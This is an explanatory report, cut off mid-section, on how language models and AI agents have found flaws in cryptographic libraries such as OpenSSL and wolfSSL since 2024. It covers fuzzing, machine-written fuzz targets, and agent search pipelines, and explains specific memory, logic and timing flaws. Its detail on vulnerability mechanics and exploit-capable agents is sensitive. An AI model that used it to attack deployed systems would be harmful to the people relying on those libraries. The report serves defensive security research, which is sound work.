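# AI-driven discovery of vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries since 2024

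## What is in a cryptographic library, and how were its flaws found before AI?

A cryptographic library is shared code that programs call to encrypt, sign and verify data and to run secure network protocols. Browsers, web servers and phones usually rely on OpenSSL, wolfSSL, GnuTLS or one of a few others rather than their own encryption code, so a mistake in one library can expose a large part of internet traffic. Since 2024, language models have found previously unknown mistakes in these libraries. At first they wrote test programs for existing bug-hunting tools, and in 2024 Google reported a twenty-year-old OpenSSL flaw found this way. Later they began to search the code as AI agents, which use tools in a loop to read code, run programs and test suspected flaws.

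### The layers, from the bottom up

OpenSSL is the most widely used of these libraries, according to *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021). It has two parts, described in OpenSSL's *ossl-guide-libraries-introduction*. The first, libcrypto, contains the general cryptography and the code that reads certificates. The second, libssl, depends on libcrypto and contains the protocols for communicating securely over a network.

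The lowest layer of libcrypto does arithmetic on very large numbers. A processor typically handles 64 bits at a time, while an RSA key has 2,048 bits or more, so the library splits each number into machine words and handles the carries between them. Elliptic-curve arithmetic uses the same routines. Its central operation, scalar multiplication, adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. The result is quick to compute, but recovering the secret number from it is infeasible for today's computers.

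The layer above the arithmetic contains the primitives. These are the basic cryptographic operations, including block ciphers such as AES, hash functions such as SHA-256, and signature schemes. Much modern encryption uses AEAD (authenticated encryption with associated data), which hides a message and detects changes to it and to any unencrypted data that accompanies it. OpenSSL packages its primitives in "providers", including a default provider for common primitives and a legacy provider for obsolete ones such as RC4. A third provider, the FIPS module, has its own boundary because it must be tested and certified under a US government standard.

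Programs mostly use the primitives through a programming interface named EVP. A program requests an algorithm by name, supplies a key, passes in data in any number of pieces and collects the result. OpenSSL's architecture plan describes EVP as a thin wrapper that passes most calls straight to a provider. A program can still make those calls in unusual orders and with unusual data sizes, which the code behind EVP must handle.

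Cryptographic libraries also contain parsers. Certificates and keys use ASN.1, a notation and encoding in which each field starts with its type and length. CMS, a format for signed or encrypted messages, builds on ASN.1, as does PKCS#12, a file format that bundles a private key with its certificates. Parsers for these formats process bytes that an untrusted party may have chosen, often before the library has checked any signature.

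The top layer contains the protocols. TLS protects web traffic, DTLS adapts TLS to connections that may lose or reorder packets, and QUIC is a newer transport with the TLS 1.3 handshake built in. Code at this level tracks which message may come next and what each one changes.

### One connection through all of it

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current specification of TLS 1.3. When a browser connects to an online shop using this protocol, the browser's library usually picks a fresh secret number, runs a scalar multiplication with it and sends the result, called a key share, in a ClientHello message. The message also contains a random value, the protocol versions on offer and a list of cipher and hash pairs.

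The server's protocol code must parse this message while the sender is still unknown. It chooses the parameters, makes its own key share and answers with ServerHello. Each side then combines its own secret number with the other's key share to get the same shared secret. A hash-based function turns that secret into encryption keys. Rescorla specifies that every handshake message after ServerHello is encrypted.

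Next the server authenticates itself. It sends its certificate, a signature over the handshake so far, and a Finished message, which is a keyed checksum of the handshake. The browser's library decodes the certificate with the ASN.1 parser, checks that a recognised authority signed it, and uses the certificate's public key to check the server's signature. Once the browser has sent its own Finished message, the record layer splits the shopping traffic into records and protects each with an AEAD cipher. Even a flawless AES implementation can't protect this traffic if the library accepted a forged signature during the handshake.

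### Three ways to fail

A memory error is a read or write outside the memory a program should use, or a use of memory already freed. Heartbleed, from 2014, is a famous example. TLS had a "heartbeat" feature in which one side sent a short payload and its length, and the other side echoed the payload back. OpenSSL copied the number of bytes given by the stated length without checking how many had arrived. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards agency, traces the whole failure to that missing check. An attacker who sent a tiny payload with a large stated length got back up to 64 kilobytes of neighbouring memory, and OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014) warned that this could include private keys and passwords. According to Blessing and colleagues, up to 66% of websites were vulnerable when the flaw was disclosed.

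In a logic error, the code runs without a memory error but computes or accepts the wrong thing. *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, OpenSSL's list of advisories for that version, includes an example. If a program gave the AEAD cipher AES-GCM-SIV its associated data in several pieces and one piece was empty, the code dropped all the earlier pieces from the calculation, so an attacker could alter them undetected (CVE-2026-88823).

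A side channel leaks information about a secret through timing, memory access or similar behaviour. The same list includes a case from September 2026 (CVE-2026-54872) in which the time taken to sign with certain less common curves varied slightly with a secret number used to make each signature. An attacker who timed a great many signatures might work out the private key.

Blessing and colleagues collected 312 recorded flaws in eight cryptographic libraries from 2010 to 2020. Of those that had a category, 37.2% were memory errors and 27.2% were cryptographic mistakes. Among the most severe flaws, the cryptographic share fell to between 3.6% and 11.1%, depending on which version of the severity scoring system they applied. These figures could substantially understate the share of cryptographic mistakes, because the sample contains only flaws that somebody found, and the automatic tools of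 that decade were far better at finding memory errors than wrong outputs.

### How maintainers record and rate a flaw

A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. The US National Vulnerability Database assigns CVEs a category from a standard list of weaknesses, the CWE, and a severity score out of 10, the CVSS score. OpenSSL does not use CVSS and instead assigns one of four severity levels, which its *Security Policy* defines roughly as follows.

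| Level | Typical flaw | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Likely exploitable in common configurations: large leaks of server memory, easy remote theft of private keys, remote code execution | Private fix, then a new release of all supported versions as soon as possible |
| High | Lower risk, for instance because it needs a rarer configuration or affects only clients | Private fix and a new release, within a month where possible |
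| Moderate | Denial of service only, flaws in less used protocols, local flaws | Usually private until the next scheduled release |
| Low | Flaws in the command-line tool only, denial of service in clients or less common protocols, attacks that need several unlikely conditions | Public fix, which ships in the next scheduled release |

OpenSSL began with three severity levels. Its *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015) explained that the project added a fourth because High covered too broad a range.

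OpenSSL objects that CVSS scores don't reflect how widely the library is used or how likely a given configuration is to be affected. Heartbleed fits OpenSSL's description of a Critical flaw almost exactly, yet *CVE-2014-0160* (INCIBE, 2014), the entry at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a CVSS score of 5.0 (Medium) under version 2 and 7.5 (High) under version 3. Outside parties can also score a flaw far above the maintainers' own rating. *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (Mráz, 2026) added a warning about this confusion in June. An AI-found flaw may therefore have an alarming CVSS score in a press release but a rating of Low in OpenSSL's advisory.

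Counting CVEs is also a poor way to compare libraries. From 2010 to 2020 OpenSSL had 153 of them, and BoringSSL, Google's slimmed-down offshoot of OpenSSL, had one. Blessing and colleagues checked 59 flaws that came to light in OpenSSL after the split and found that BoringSSL's deletions had removed 24 of them. BoringSSL shared the other 35, even though it had only one CVE. CVE counts depend on each project's policy too. OpenSSL's threat model excludes attacks that need access to the same physical machine, such as side channels between two programs on one computer, and misuse of functions that applications should never expose to an attacker. The project may still fix such problems, but it issues no CVE for them.

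Most serious flaws go through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately, they prepare a fix, and the details come out with the fix. At OpenSSL, finders email a security response team. For anything rated Moderate or above, the team usually sends patches to operating-system distributors about two weeks before the release. About a week before the release, it publicly announces the date and severity but gives no details. Under the policy, embargoes should last "days and weeks, not months or years".

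The eventual advisory lists the severity, the affected versions, the CWE, whether the flaw affects the FIPS module, who wrote the fix and, usually, who found the flaw. The credit for finding it usually names people and their employers rather than their tools. A flaw counts as AI-found if its finder or the official credit attributes the discovery, or a substantial part of it, to an AI system, so the evidence for the AI's role often comes from the finder alone, even when the maintainers have confirmed the flaw.

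### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other detectable errors. It has been the main automatic way to find memory errors in C code, including OpenSSL.

A library runs only when a program calls it, so someone must first write a fuzz target, which many researchers call a harness. This is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the function under test. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists four tasks for the target: converting raw bytes into arguments of the right type, calling the library's functions in a meaningful order, handling errors without crashing, and releasing all resources before it returns. The target should also behave the same way each time it gets the same input. TLS depends on random numbers, so OpenSSL's client and server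 targets replace them with predictable ones.

The fuzzer starts from a collection of sample inputs, called the corpus, and mutates them by flipping a bit, inserting a byte or splicing two samples together. Markers that the compiler has added to the library show which parts of the code each input reached. When a mutated input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and mutates it further. This technique, called coverage guidance, makes fuzzing far more effective. The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a popular fuzzer, demonstrates it on a toy function that crashes only if the input begins with "HI!". Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, so guessing all three at once would usually take millions of attempts. But an input that starts with H gets one step further into the function than one that doesn't, so the fuzzer keeps it and then only has to find the I. In the manual's sample run,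 the fuzzer reached new code at attempts 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the crash came soon afterwards.

When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash to a file so that a developer can replay it. The developer still has to find the underlying bug, because, as *Orion* (2025) points out, corrupted data can move through the program before it causes a visible failure.

Many memory errors don't crash the program. To catch these, developers compile the library with sanitizers, which add checks that report memory errors as the program runs. OpenSSL's fuzzing instructions enable one sanitizer for memory errors and another for operations whose result the C language leaves undefined. With a suitable target and a sanitizer, fuzzing can be very fast. LLVM's manual links to a tutorial on detecting Heartbleed in one second, a flaw that had been in released versions of OpenSSL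 for just over two years before it was found.

Fuzzing therefore misses flaws in code that no target reaches and errors that nothing detects. An OpenSSL flaw from November 2026, CVE-2026-35190, is an example of both. A server with an unusual setting, the "Suite B" certificate flag, could read past the end of a two-item list while processing a ClientHello. Default configurations never run that code, so a fuzz target that starts an ordinary server would miss the flaw however long it ran. In a normal build, the server reads a few bytes of harmless neighbouring data and keeps running, so a target with the right setting but no sanitizer would trigger the error without detecting it.

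Fuzz targets can miss whole file formats. The fuzz directory of OpenSSL 3.6.0, in Debian's source index, has 30 targets, none of them for PKCS#12; a later copy of the directory has a 31st that is. Code that a target does reach may still contain flaws, since a line can run thousands of times without the one combination of flags and data that breaks it. Google gave this as a reason why hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing had missed the flaws it found in 2024.

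Fuzz targets can have bugs too. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 of them from 70 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, using a checker built on a language model. They reported 53 violations of their correctness rules, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 45. Several library flaws came to light after the targets were repaired, including an out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old cipher. That flaw was more than 25 years old, and a faulty target had been masking it.

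The second blind spot is harder to fix. Fuzzing researchers call whatever detects an error a bug oracle, and *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025) separates oracles for memory corruption, where sanitizers are standard, from those for bugs that do not crash. Most logic errors in cryptography are of the second kind. The faulty AES-GCM-SIV code, for example, returned a well-formed result every time. Timing leaks are even harder for a fuzzer to detect because the output is correct.

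### Reading, test vectors and proof

Test vectors are fixed inputs with known correct outputs, so they can reveal when a library computes a wrong answer. Project Wycheproof collects vectors that test for known attacks and common implementation bugs. Google (2016) cautioned that passing them shows only that a library resists the attacks they test for. For example, the code with the AES-GCM-SIV flaw passes a test vector that supplies the associated data in one piece.

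Static analysis examines source code without running it. It can cover code that no fuzz target reaches, but it detects only the patterns its designers described and tends to raise many false alarms. A human auditor who knows the relevant standard can notice that a required step is missing, which most automatic tools cannot do. But auditors have a lot of code to read, and OpenSSL alone had about 269,000 lines of C and C++ on the day Heartbleed became public.

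Even with all these methods in use, flaws often lasted for years. Blessing and colleagues measured the time from the first vulnerable release to the patched one for 201 flaws in OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS. The median was 4.18 years, and for NSS alone it was more than 12.

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that code meets a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the code must do. A proof can establish that a multiplication routine returns the right product for every pair of numbers, whereas a fuzzer might try a billion pairs. The guarantee covers only the code and properties in the specification, so a proof of correct output does not show whether the routine leaks its inputs through timing. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be right, including the specification, the proof checker, the compiler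 and the hardware. Certification of a FIPS module, by contrast, rests on tests, and a certified module may contain no formally verified code.

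## How did a machine-written fuzz target find a twenty-year-old flaw in OpenSSL?

On 16 September 2024, Google told OpenSSL about a memory error, CVE-2024-9143, in a rarely used part of its elliptic-curve code. A language model had written the fuzz target that exposed the error, but the model did not spot it. The fuzzer found the input that made OpenSSL access memory outside an array.

Google publicly announced the discovery two months later in *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024). The post covered 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, all found, according to Google, with AI-generated or AI-enhanced fuzz targets. The company called these discoveries a milestone for automated vulnerability finding.

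### Writing a target without a programmer

In 2023 Google's OSS-Fuzz service ran on more than 1,000 open-source projects but reached only about 30% of the average project's code. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) cites recent research suggesting that adding fuzz targets was the most effective way to reach more of the code. People had to write these targets by hand, and many maintainers are volunteers, so Google built OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a framework that uses a language model to write them.

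A tool called Fuzz Introspector first picks out promising code that the existing targets barely reach. The framework then builds a prompt about one function. In 2023 the prompts were simple and included a few fixed examples. The model often invented missing details about a project, so Google later indexed the projects in OSS-Fuzz so that each prompt could include the function's source, the definitions of the types it uses, cross-references to related code, and existing unit tests. Type definitions help the model build valid arguments. Unit tests and calling code show what a program must set up before it calls the function.

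Google published part of one such prompt, for a function that decodes base64 text. It contains the function's signature, its full source and the source of other functions that refer to it. The instructions require a target that compiles and calls the function.

The model's first draft of a fuzz target often fails to compile. In one of Google's examples, the model used a type that did not exist in the web library it was testing. The framework sends the compiler's error messages back to the model, which revises the target and tries again.

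A target that compiles can still be wrong, so the framework runs it briefly. An instant crash usually means the target contains a mistake. The model's target for the database engine SQLite, for example, tried to open a stored value in a table before any table existed. After the crash, the model added a command to create the table first.

The corrected target then runs for much longer on Google's fuzzing machines. When it crashes, the framework gives the model the crash report, the target's code and the relevant library code, and prompts it to determine whether the bug is in the target or the library. In Google's example, the sanitizer reported a use of freed memory inside the compression library Snappy, but the target had freed the data while Snappy was still using it. The model correctly identified the target as the source of the bug. Without that check, Snappy's maintainers might have received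 a false report.

Google automated these tasks in stages.

| Date | What the system did without a programmer | Results Google reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Chose code to test, drafted targets, repaired compile errors | Line coverage of tinyxml2, a small XML library, rose from 38% to 69% |
| January 2024 | The same tasks, on more than 300 projects | More coverage in 160 projects; two new vulnerabilities |
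| November 2024 | Also ran the targets, repaired their runtime mistakes and sorted the crashes | More coverage in 272 C/C++ projects; 26 new vulnerabilities |

The January stage kept the same task but increased its scale. Google also released the framework as open source (*Scaling security with AI*, 2024). In November 2024, people still reviewed the crashes, and Google expected its results to contain more vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported by then.

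The 272 projects gained over 370,000 lines of coverage, an average of about 1,360 each. The gains were very uneven. Coverage of one project rose from 77 lines to 5,434, while at the start of the year the model had failed to produce a working target for many others.

Code-bison, a code-writing model on Google's Vertex AI platform, wrote the fuzz targets that led to all 26 finds, according to SC Media's *Google’s AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities*. The framework could also use Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models. Code-bison dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, but it only had to write a short, plausible program. The compiler caught many of its mistakes, and the fuzzer searched for the bugs.

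In the 2023 trial, the model wrote a working fuzz target for an area of OpenSSL that no earlier target had covered. The target rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, which OpenSSL had patched the year before. Google took this as a sign that more coverage would also reveal unknown flaws, and CVE-2024-9143 was the first to confirm this in OpenSSL.

### A list with no zero in it

Elliptic-curve arithmetic needs a field, which is a set of values that a program can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Most curves in use today take their values from the whole numbers modulo a large prime. OpenSSL also supports binary curves, whose values are polynomials with coefficients of 0 or 1. The library adds two of these with an exclusive-or of their bits, so x + x = 0, and addition and subtraction are the same operation. Multiplication can produce a polynomial whose degree is too high, so the library divides the product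 by a fixed "field polynomial" and keeps the remainder.

For one standard field, that polynomial is x^163 + x^7 + x^6 + x^3 + 1. Dividing it by itself leaves no remainder, so it counts as zero, and x^163 equals x^7 + x^6 + x^3 + 1. The library can therefore replace any term of degree 163 or above with four lower ones. For example, x^170 becomes x^14 + x^13 + x^10 + x^7. The library repeats this until no such terms remain.

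A program can pass this polynomial to OpenSSL as a 164-bit number in which only bits 163, 7, 6, 3 and 0 are 1. One function converts the number to a short list of exponents and adds −1 to mark the end:

[163, 7, 6, 3, 0, −1]

Another function uses the list to do the swaps. It starts at the second entry and, for each exponent, folds the high bits down to the right position. In OpenSSL's code before the fix, this loop stopped only at the exponent 0 and never checked for −1. Separate code then dealt with the constant term, the "+ 1" at the end of the polynomial.

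That shortcut is safe for any valid field polynomial. Such a polynomial can't have smaller factors, so it must have a constant term; otherwise x would divide it. A comment above the function gave 0 as the last exponent, and a formal proof of the function would have needed the same condition, but the functions that called it didn't check that the last exponent was 0.

OpenSSL developer Viktor Dukhovni wrote the fix. Dukhovni (2024), in *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse*, included a test with the bits 11110010, which stand for x^7 + x^6 + x^5 + x^4 + x. This polynomial has no constant term, so its list has no 0:

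[7, 6, 5, 4, 1, −1]

Here the old loop treats −1 as another exponent. In one of the affected functions, the array has room for exactly six entries, so the next read is already outside it. The loop keeps reading neighbouring memory as if it held exponents until it reaches a zero. For each stray value, it calculates which part of the number to change, and the resulting write can land well outside the number's own memory.

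The main fix changed one condition so that the conversion function rejects any polynomial whose lowest bit is 0, instead of only the zero polynomial. Dukhovni also fixed two related problems. The old function could return the same count for a five-term and a six-term polynomial, although OpenSSL's binary-curve code supports only three or five terms. It had no limit on the degree, so a huge polynomial could tie up the processor.

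### Why certificates could not trigger it

OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw Low in its advisory of 16 October because it is hard for an attacker to get a bad polynomial into the code. The flaw is still a memory error that can write out of bounds, and the project said it could not easily rule out remote code execution.

Most protocols that use elliptic curves refer to a standard curve by name, so the other party never sends a polynomial. The rest, as far as OpenSSL's developers knew, use an encoding called X9.62. For a five-term polynomial, X9.62 gives the highest exponent and the three in the middle. The final "+ 1" is implied, so an attacker can't leave it out.

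Certificates use the same encoding. Their rules forbid explicit curve parameters, but OpenSSL's TLS code enforces this only after decoding the certificate. An attacker could therefore make OpenSSL decode explicit parameters, but the polynomial in them would still have a constant term. To be vulnerable, an application would have to accept polynomials from untrusted sources in some "exotic" format and pass them directly to OpenSSL's low-level functions. The OpenSSL project thought such an application was unlikely to exist.

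The flaw affected OpenSSL versions 1.0.2 to 3.3 but not the 3.x FIPS modules. OpenSSL published the fix in its code repository 30 days after Google's report and left it for the next scheduled releases. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-9143 openssl* (2024) also lists the severity as low.

The X9.62 encoding is probably also why years of fuzzing had missed the flaw. A fuzz target that feeds certificates or keys to OpenSSL can reach the faulty loop, and the fuzzer can mutate the polynomial's middle exponents, but it can't remove the constant term because no bytes in the file represent it. A coverage report would still count the loop as tested. The AI-written target must have bypassed the decoder and passed a polynomial to the low-level code.

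Another of Google's finds shows the same limit of coverage as a measure. In cJSON, a library that reads JSON data, an AI-generated target found a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written target.

### Could a person have found it?

Google wrote that the flaw "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans". The claim is plausible given how X9.62 works. OpenSSL also had a fuzz target for arithmetic on large numbers, but the source code shows that this target tests ordinary whole numbers rather than binary polynomials. Google's announcement does not include the target-by-target comparison needed to verify the claim.

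The claim concerns the targets that existed and is little evidence of what people could have written. Any programmer who wanted to fuzz the binary-curve functions could have passed them raw polynomials, and writing one more target for OpenSSL would hardly have been a major project. Google estimated that a person would need at least a day to match its model's work on tinyxml2, for which it showed five targets.

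People had found several other bugs in the same file. OpenSSL's change history records a 2008 fix by Huang Ying for a possible infinite loop in the same reduction function. In November 2022 a developer of LibreSSL, the OpenBSD project's offshoot of OpenSSL, fixed a different bug in the function that makes the list of exponents. The following April the LibreSSL developers deleted the whole file, and the entry in OpenBSD's change log said the binary-field code "won't be missed". Dukhovni's fix also cites an earlier public report of a "closely related issue" in OpenSSL.

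Another near miss came nine months before Google's report, when Bing Shi told OpenSSL that its division code for binary fields would run forever if the field polynomial was 1. Caswell (2023), in *Avoid an infinite loop in BN_GF2m_mod_inv*, fixed the hang but did not treat it as a security issue, reasoning that no sensible program would supply that value and that OpenSSL's own code did not seem able to produce it. This was a fair judgement about that bug, but developers who regard invalid polynomials as the caller's mistake have little reason to spend a day writing a fuzz target that generates them. A language model can write targets for thousands of such neglected functions at little cost, which explains Google's success better than any special insight into this function.

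Older code also supports Google's estimate that the flaw is "likely" two decades old. A copy of OpenSSL 0.9.8 published by Apple contains the same loop, which stops only at 0, and that version was first released in 2005. Its list stored only non-negative numbers, so it could not hold a −1. OpenSSL changed the list format in 2006, but the loop still depended on a zero.

The discovery can be a "milestone", as Google called it, even though OpenSSL rated the flaw's severity "Low". It was good evidence that a model could do the skilled work of writing a fuzz target and so expose an old flaw in heavily fuzzed code, but it removed very little danger for OpenSSL's users. Google's announcement twice called the library critical but did not mention the flaw's severity. It also described the flaw as "discovered by LLMs", although the model wrote the fuzz target and the fuzzer found the flaw by running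 it. With that qualification, the flaw does count as AI-found, since OpenSSL's advisory names Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen as the reporter.

### From new targets to repaired ones

Language models have since helped expose an even older OpenSSL flaw, the out-of-bounds read in the DES code. That discovery followed the repair of a faulty fuzz target in Sheng and colleagues' audit, not the writing of a new one. Machine-written targets can also be faulty, and although Google's brief trial run catches faults that cause an instant crash, it would pass a target that skips half the function without an error.

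In November 2024, Google planned to turn the model into an AI agent by giving it tools such as debuggers and letting it plan its own steps. Google also wanted the model to write patches. In an experiment Google described in January 2024, this approach had fixed 15% of the bugs it was tried on.

*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz began offering automatic patches in July 2026. When the fuzzer finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, the service sends the crash details and source code to CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a fix. The service then checks that the patched code compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. During the trial period, Google's engineers also review every patch, and projects that restrict AI-written code receive none. Kilian and Ingram gave no success rate.

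CVE-2024-9143 shows why such patches are difficult to judge. A patch could have stopped the crash by making the loop check for −1, but the program would then have continued calculating with a polynomial that doesn't define a field. Dukhovni instead made the program reject the polynomial at the start, which required some knowledge of the mathematics.

Kilian and Ingram also argued that fuzzing remains worthwhile now that agents can search code directly. They wrote that agents often raise false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously, whereas OSS-Fuzz is free and has a "near-zero" false positive rate. Both work for Google, which runs the service, but their claim about false positives has some support because a fuzzer's report includes an input that reproduces the crash. The low rate still depends on correct targets, since a faulty target can cause a reproducible crash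 when the library is not at fault, as happened in the Snappy case.

### What a crash cannot reveal

Most of the 26 vulnerabilities were out-of-bounds reads, as SC Media reported. Sanitizers detect these, but not wrong answers.

In the binary-field code, for example, a fuzz target could repeatedly try the polynomial x^4 + x^2 + 1 without reporting anything, even though it does not define a field. The polynomial has a constant term, so it passes the check that Dukhovni added, and the loop stops where it should. But it equals x^2 + x + 1 squared, so a program that uses it as the field polynomial and squares x^2 + x + 1 gets zero, which cannot happen in a real field because two non-zero values never multiply to zero. OpenBSD's *BN_GF2m_add*, the manual page for LibreSSL's version of these functions, warned that unsuitable polynomials "silently produce nonsensical results".

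A fuzz target needs its own correctness check to detect such an error. OpenSSL's large-number target, for example, calculates a^b mod c by a fast method and a simple method and confirms that the answers agree. Other targets could alter one byte of a signed message and confirm that the library then rejects the signature, or compare two libraries' results for the same input.

A fuzz target can miss encryption flaws if its only check is the obvious one of encrypting a message, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original. In the AES-GCM-SIV flaw, for example, OpenSSL ignored some of the associated data if one piece of it was empty. If the target supplied the same pieces both times, encryption and decryption would ignore the same data, and the message would come back intact. To catch the flaw, the target would have to change the ignored data before decryption and expect a failure,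 or compare the result with one for the same data in a single piece. None of these checks would detect timing leaks.

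## How do AI agents search a library for flaws?

An AI agent reads the library's source code, looks for assumptions the programmer made, and tries to work out how an attacker could make one of them false. It may then need only a single input to test the idea, whereas a fuzzer can run a faulty line of code millions of times without trying an input that triggers the flaw.

CVE-2025-9230, a memory error in OpenSSL's CMS code, is a simple example of a flaw that is easier to find by reading code than by fuzzing. When OpenSSL unwraps a key with a password, the result should contain a length byte, three check bytes and then the key, so it must be at least four bytes longer than the stated length. The code subtracted the four instead of adding it, and could therefore copy data past the end of a buffer. A careful reader only has to notice the minus sign, but random data passes the check bytes only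 about once in 16.8 million attempts, and a fuzzer usually can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. The security start-up AISLE (2025) found the error with its AI analyser in August 2025, more than 15 years after it entered the code.

The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, already ran five static analysers and Google's OSS-Fuzz on their code and fixed everything these reported. An AI analyser still flagged over 200 new potential problems, according to curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2025, *A new breed of analyzers*).

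### From suspicion to patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search method in unusual detail. The researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, which the company at first released only to selected partners. They put a project and its source code in a container with no internet access and started Anthropic's coding agent there. Their one-paragraph prompt amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

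The agent needs a place to start, since a library like wolfSSL has about two million lines of code. Anthropic first has the model rank every file from 1, for files that only define constants, to 5, for files that parse data from the internet or handle logins. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest-ranked. In *Refute-or-Promote*, a study by a single researcher, Agarwal (2026) instead directed agents to the code that developers had edited most in the past year and gave them a summary of earlier CVEs in the project and related projects.

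The agent next states a suspicion, such as "this function uses a length without checking it". It must then trace the data backwards to see whether an attacker controls that length, because another function may already have rejected bad values. In OpenSSL's binary-field code, for example, the X9.62 encoding kept bad polynomials out of certificates, so an agent that read only the faulty loop would have overstated the danger.

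If the suspect code looks reachable, the agent writes a test and runs it. It can add print statements, use a debugger, or change the input and try again. Sanitizers make memory errors easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search the Firefox browser, and all 112 memory errors they reported to Mozilla were real.

To filter out real bugs that would affect almost nobody, a fresh agent receives the finished report with the question "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" Giving each agent its own file reduces duplicates within a project, but someone else may have already reported the same flaw. In *Chai*, a system from UC Berkeley (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent therefore searches public bug trackers and CVE records before it drafts a report.

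The final report explains the flaw's cause and how to reproduce it, and often includes a patch. At Anthropic, AISLE and Berkeley, people check at least the most important reports before the maintainers see them.

Most runs find nothing important. Carlini and colleagues ran their agents about a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system, which turned up one serious flaw and several dozen lesser findings.

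### Errors that never crash

An agent can compare code with what the relevant standard requires, so it can also find logic errors. The comparison may be simple, as with CVE-2026-5466, a flaw in wolfSSL. The library's verifier for ECCSI, a less common signature scheme, never checked that two numbers in each signature were in the permitted range. If both were zero, the final comparison became "zero equals zero", and the library accepted the signature for any message. The function returned "valid" and the program continued normally, so a fuzzer would have had no crash to detect.

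According to Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC*, Claude found it by reading the code, and nobody had reproduced it by running the library. The evidence was still good, because the standard states the range and anyone can see that the check is missing. wolfSSL agreed with the High rating and added the checks.

Timing leaks are also visible in source code. One of the first flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL was a loop whose number of steps depended on a secret value.

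The disadvantage is that the agent no longer has a crash to prove that a flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate logic errors nearly as reliably as memory errors. Agarwal ran into this problem while searching OpenSSL with more than 80 agents. Ten of them reviewed a suspected "padding oracle" flaw in the CMS code, and all ten wrongly concluded that it was real.

In a padding oracle, software reveals whether an altered message decrypts to correctly padded data. An attacker who sends enough altered messages can use the answers to decrypt the original. Agarwal's agents assumed that correct padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real message key and would then behave differently. But only the original message yields the real key. An altered message that happens to have correct padding gives OpenSSL a wrong key, and the next integrity check fails just as it does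 after bad padding. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and both wrong-key cases returned the same value.

Agarwal then required a test for every finding. This helps only if the test measures the right thing. In a later search of wolfSSL, one test detected its own calculation of a secret value and reported it as a leak from the library.

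Confirming a finding is even harder when it can't be tested. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes work on the algorithms themselves rather than the libraries that implement them. Mythos Preview took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, but the attack requires far too many resources to run. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

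### Asking thirteen libraries the same question

Villa and colleagues use differential testing as a partial substitute for a crash as a sign of a flaw. Their system gives the same certificate to 13 libraries and compares the results. If one library accepts a certificate that the other 12 reject, that library has probably made a mistake, and nobody needs to know the correct result in advance to detect it.

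The agent proposes a change to a valid chain of certificates, such as altering a field that limits what a certificate may do. An ordinary program then builds and signs the new chain, so the agent doesn't have to get the encoding right, and anyone can replay the same bytes later. If the libraries give different results, the system removes the changes one at a time to find the smallest set that still causes the difference. The agent sees why each library accepted or rejected the chain and uses this to choose its next change.

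Running many agents at once did not automatically improve coverage, because they shared a model and a list of past flaws and kept trying the same famous attacks. Villa and colleagues divided the work into small areas and had each agent work in one area at a time. A scheduler tried every area once, then kept picking the area with the highest score. The score was the area's rate of new results so far plus a bonus that grew while the area went unused.

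With 1,500 certificate chains, the system found 147 different patterns of acceptance and rejection. The best earlier tool, MLCerts, found 73 with about 500,000 certificates, at roughly ten times the cost. But no other tool found 43 of those 73 patterns, so the older method still has some use.

Two of the flaws behind these disagreements caused wolfSSL to accept invalid certificate chains, and the maintainers patched both within hours. Anthropic had recently searched wolfSSL with Mythos Preview and had not reported either flaw.

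Most disagreements between libraries are not vulnerabilities, because standards leave some choices to the programmer and two libraries can differ while both following the rules. People therefore reviewed every report, and preparing a disclosure took them two to five hours. Comparing libraries misses mistakes that all of them share, and it can't detect timing leaks, which don't change the libraries' answers.

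### What the companies have published

**AISLE** began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. Stanislav Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, wrote in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days* (2026) that the system scans and analyzes code, triages what it finds, writes and checks patches, and builds a working exploit where necessary. People choose the targets and supervise the system but, by his account, do not find the flaws themselves. They also review the reports and patches for important projects, though Fort says this rarely changes anything. OpenSSL's maintainers praised the reports' quality, and five of the twelve fixes in the January 2026 release used patches AISLE had proposed.

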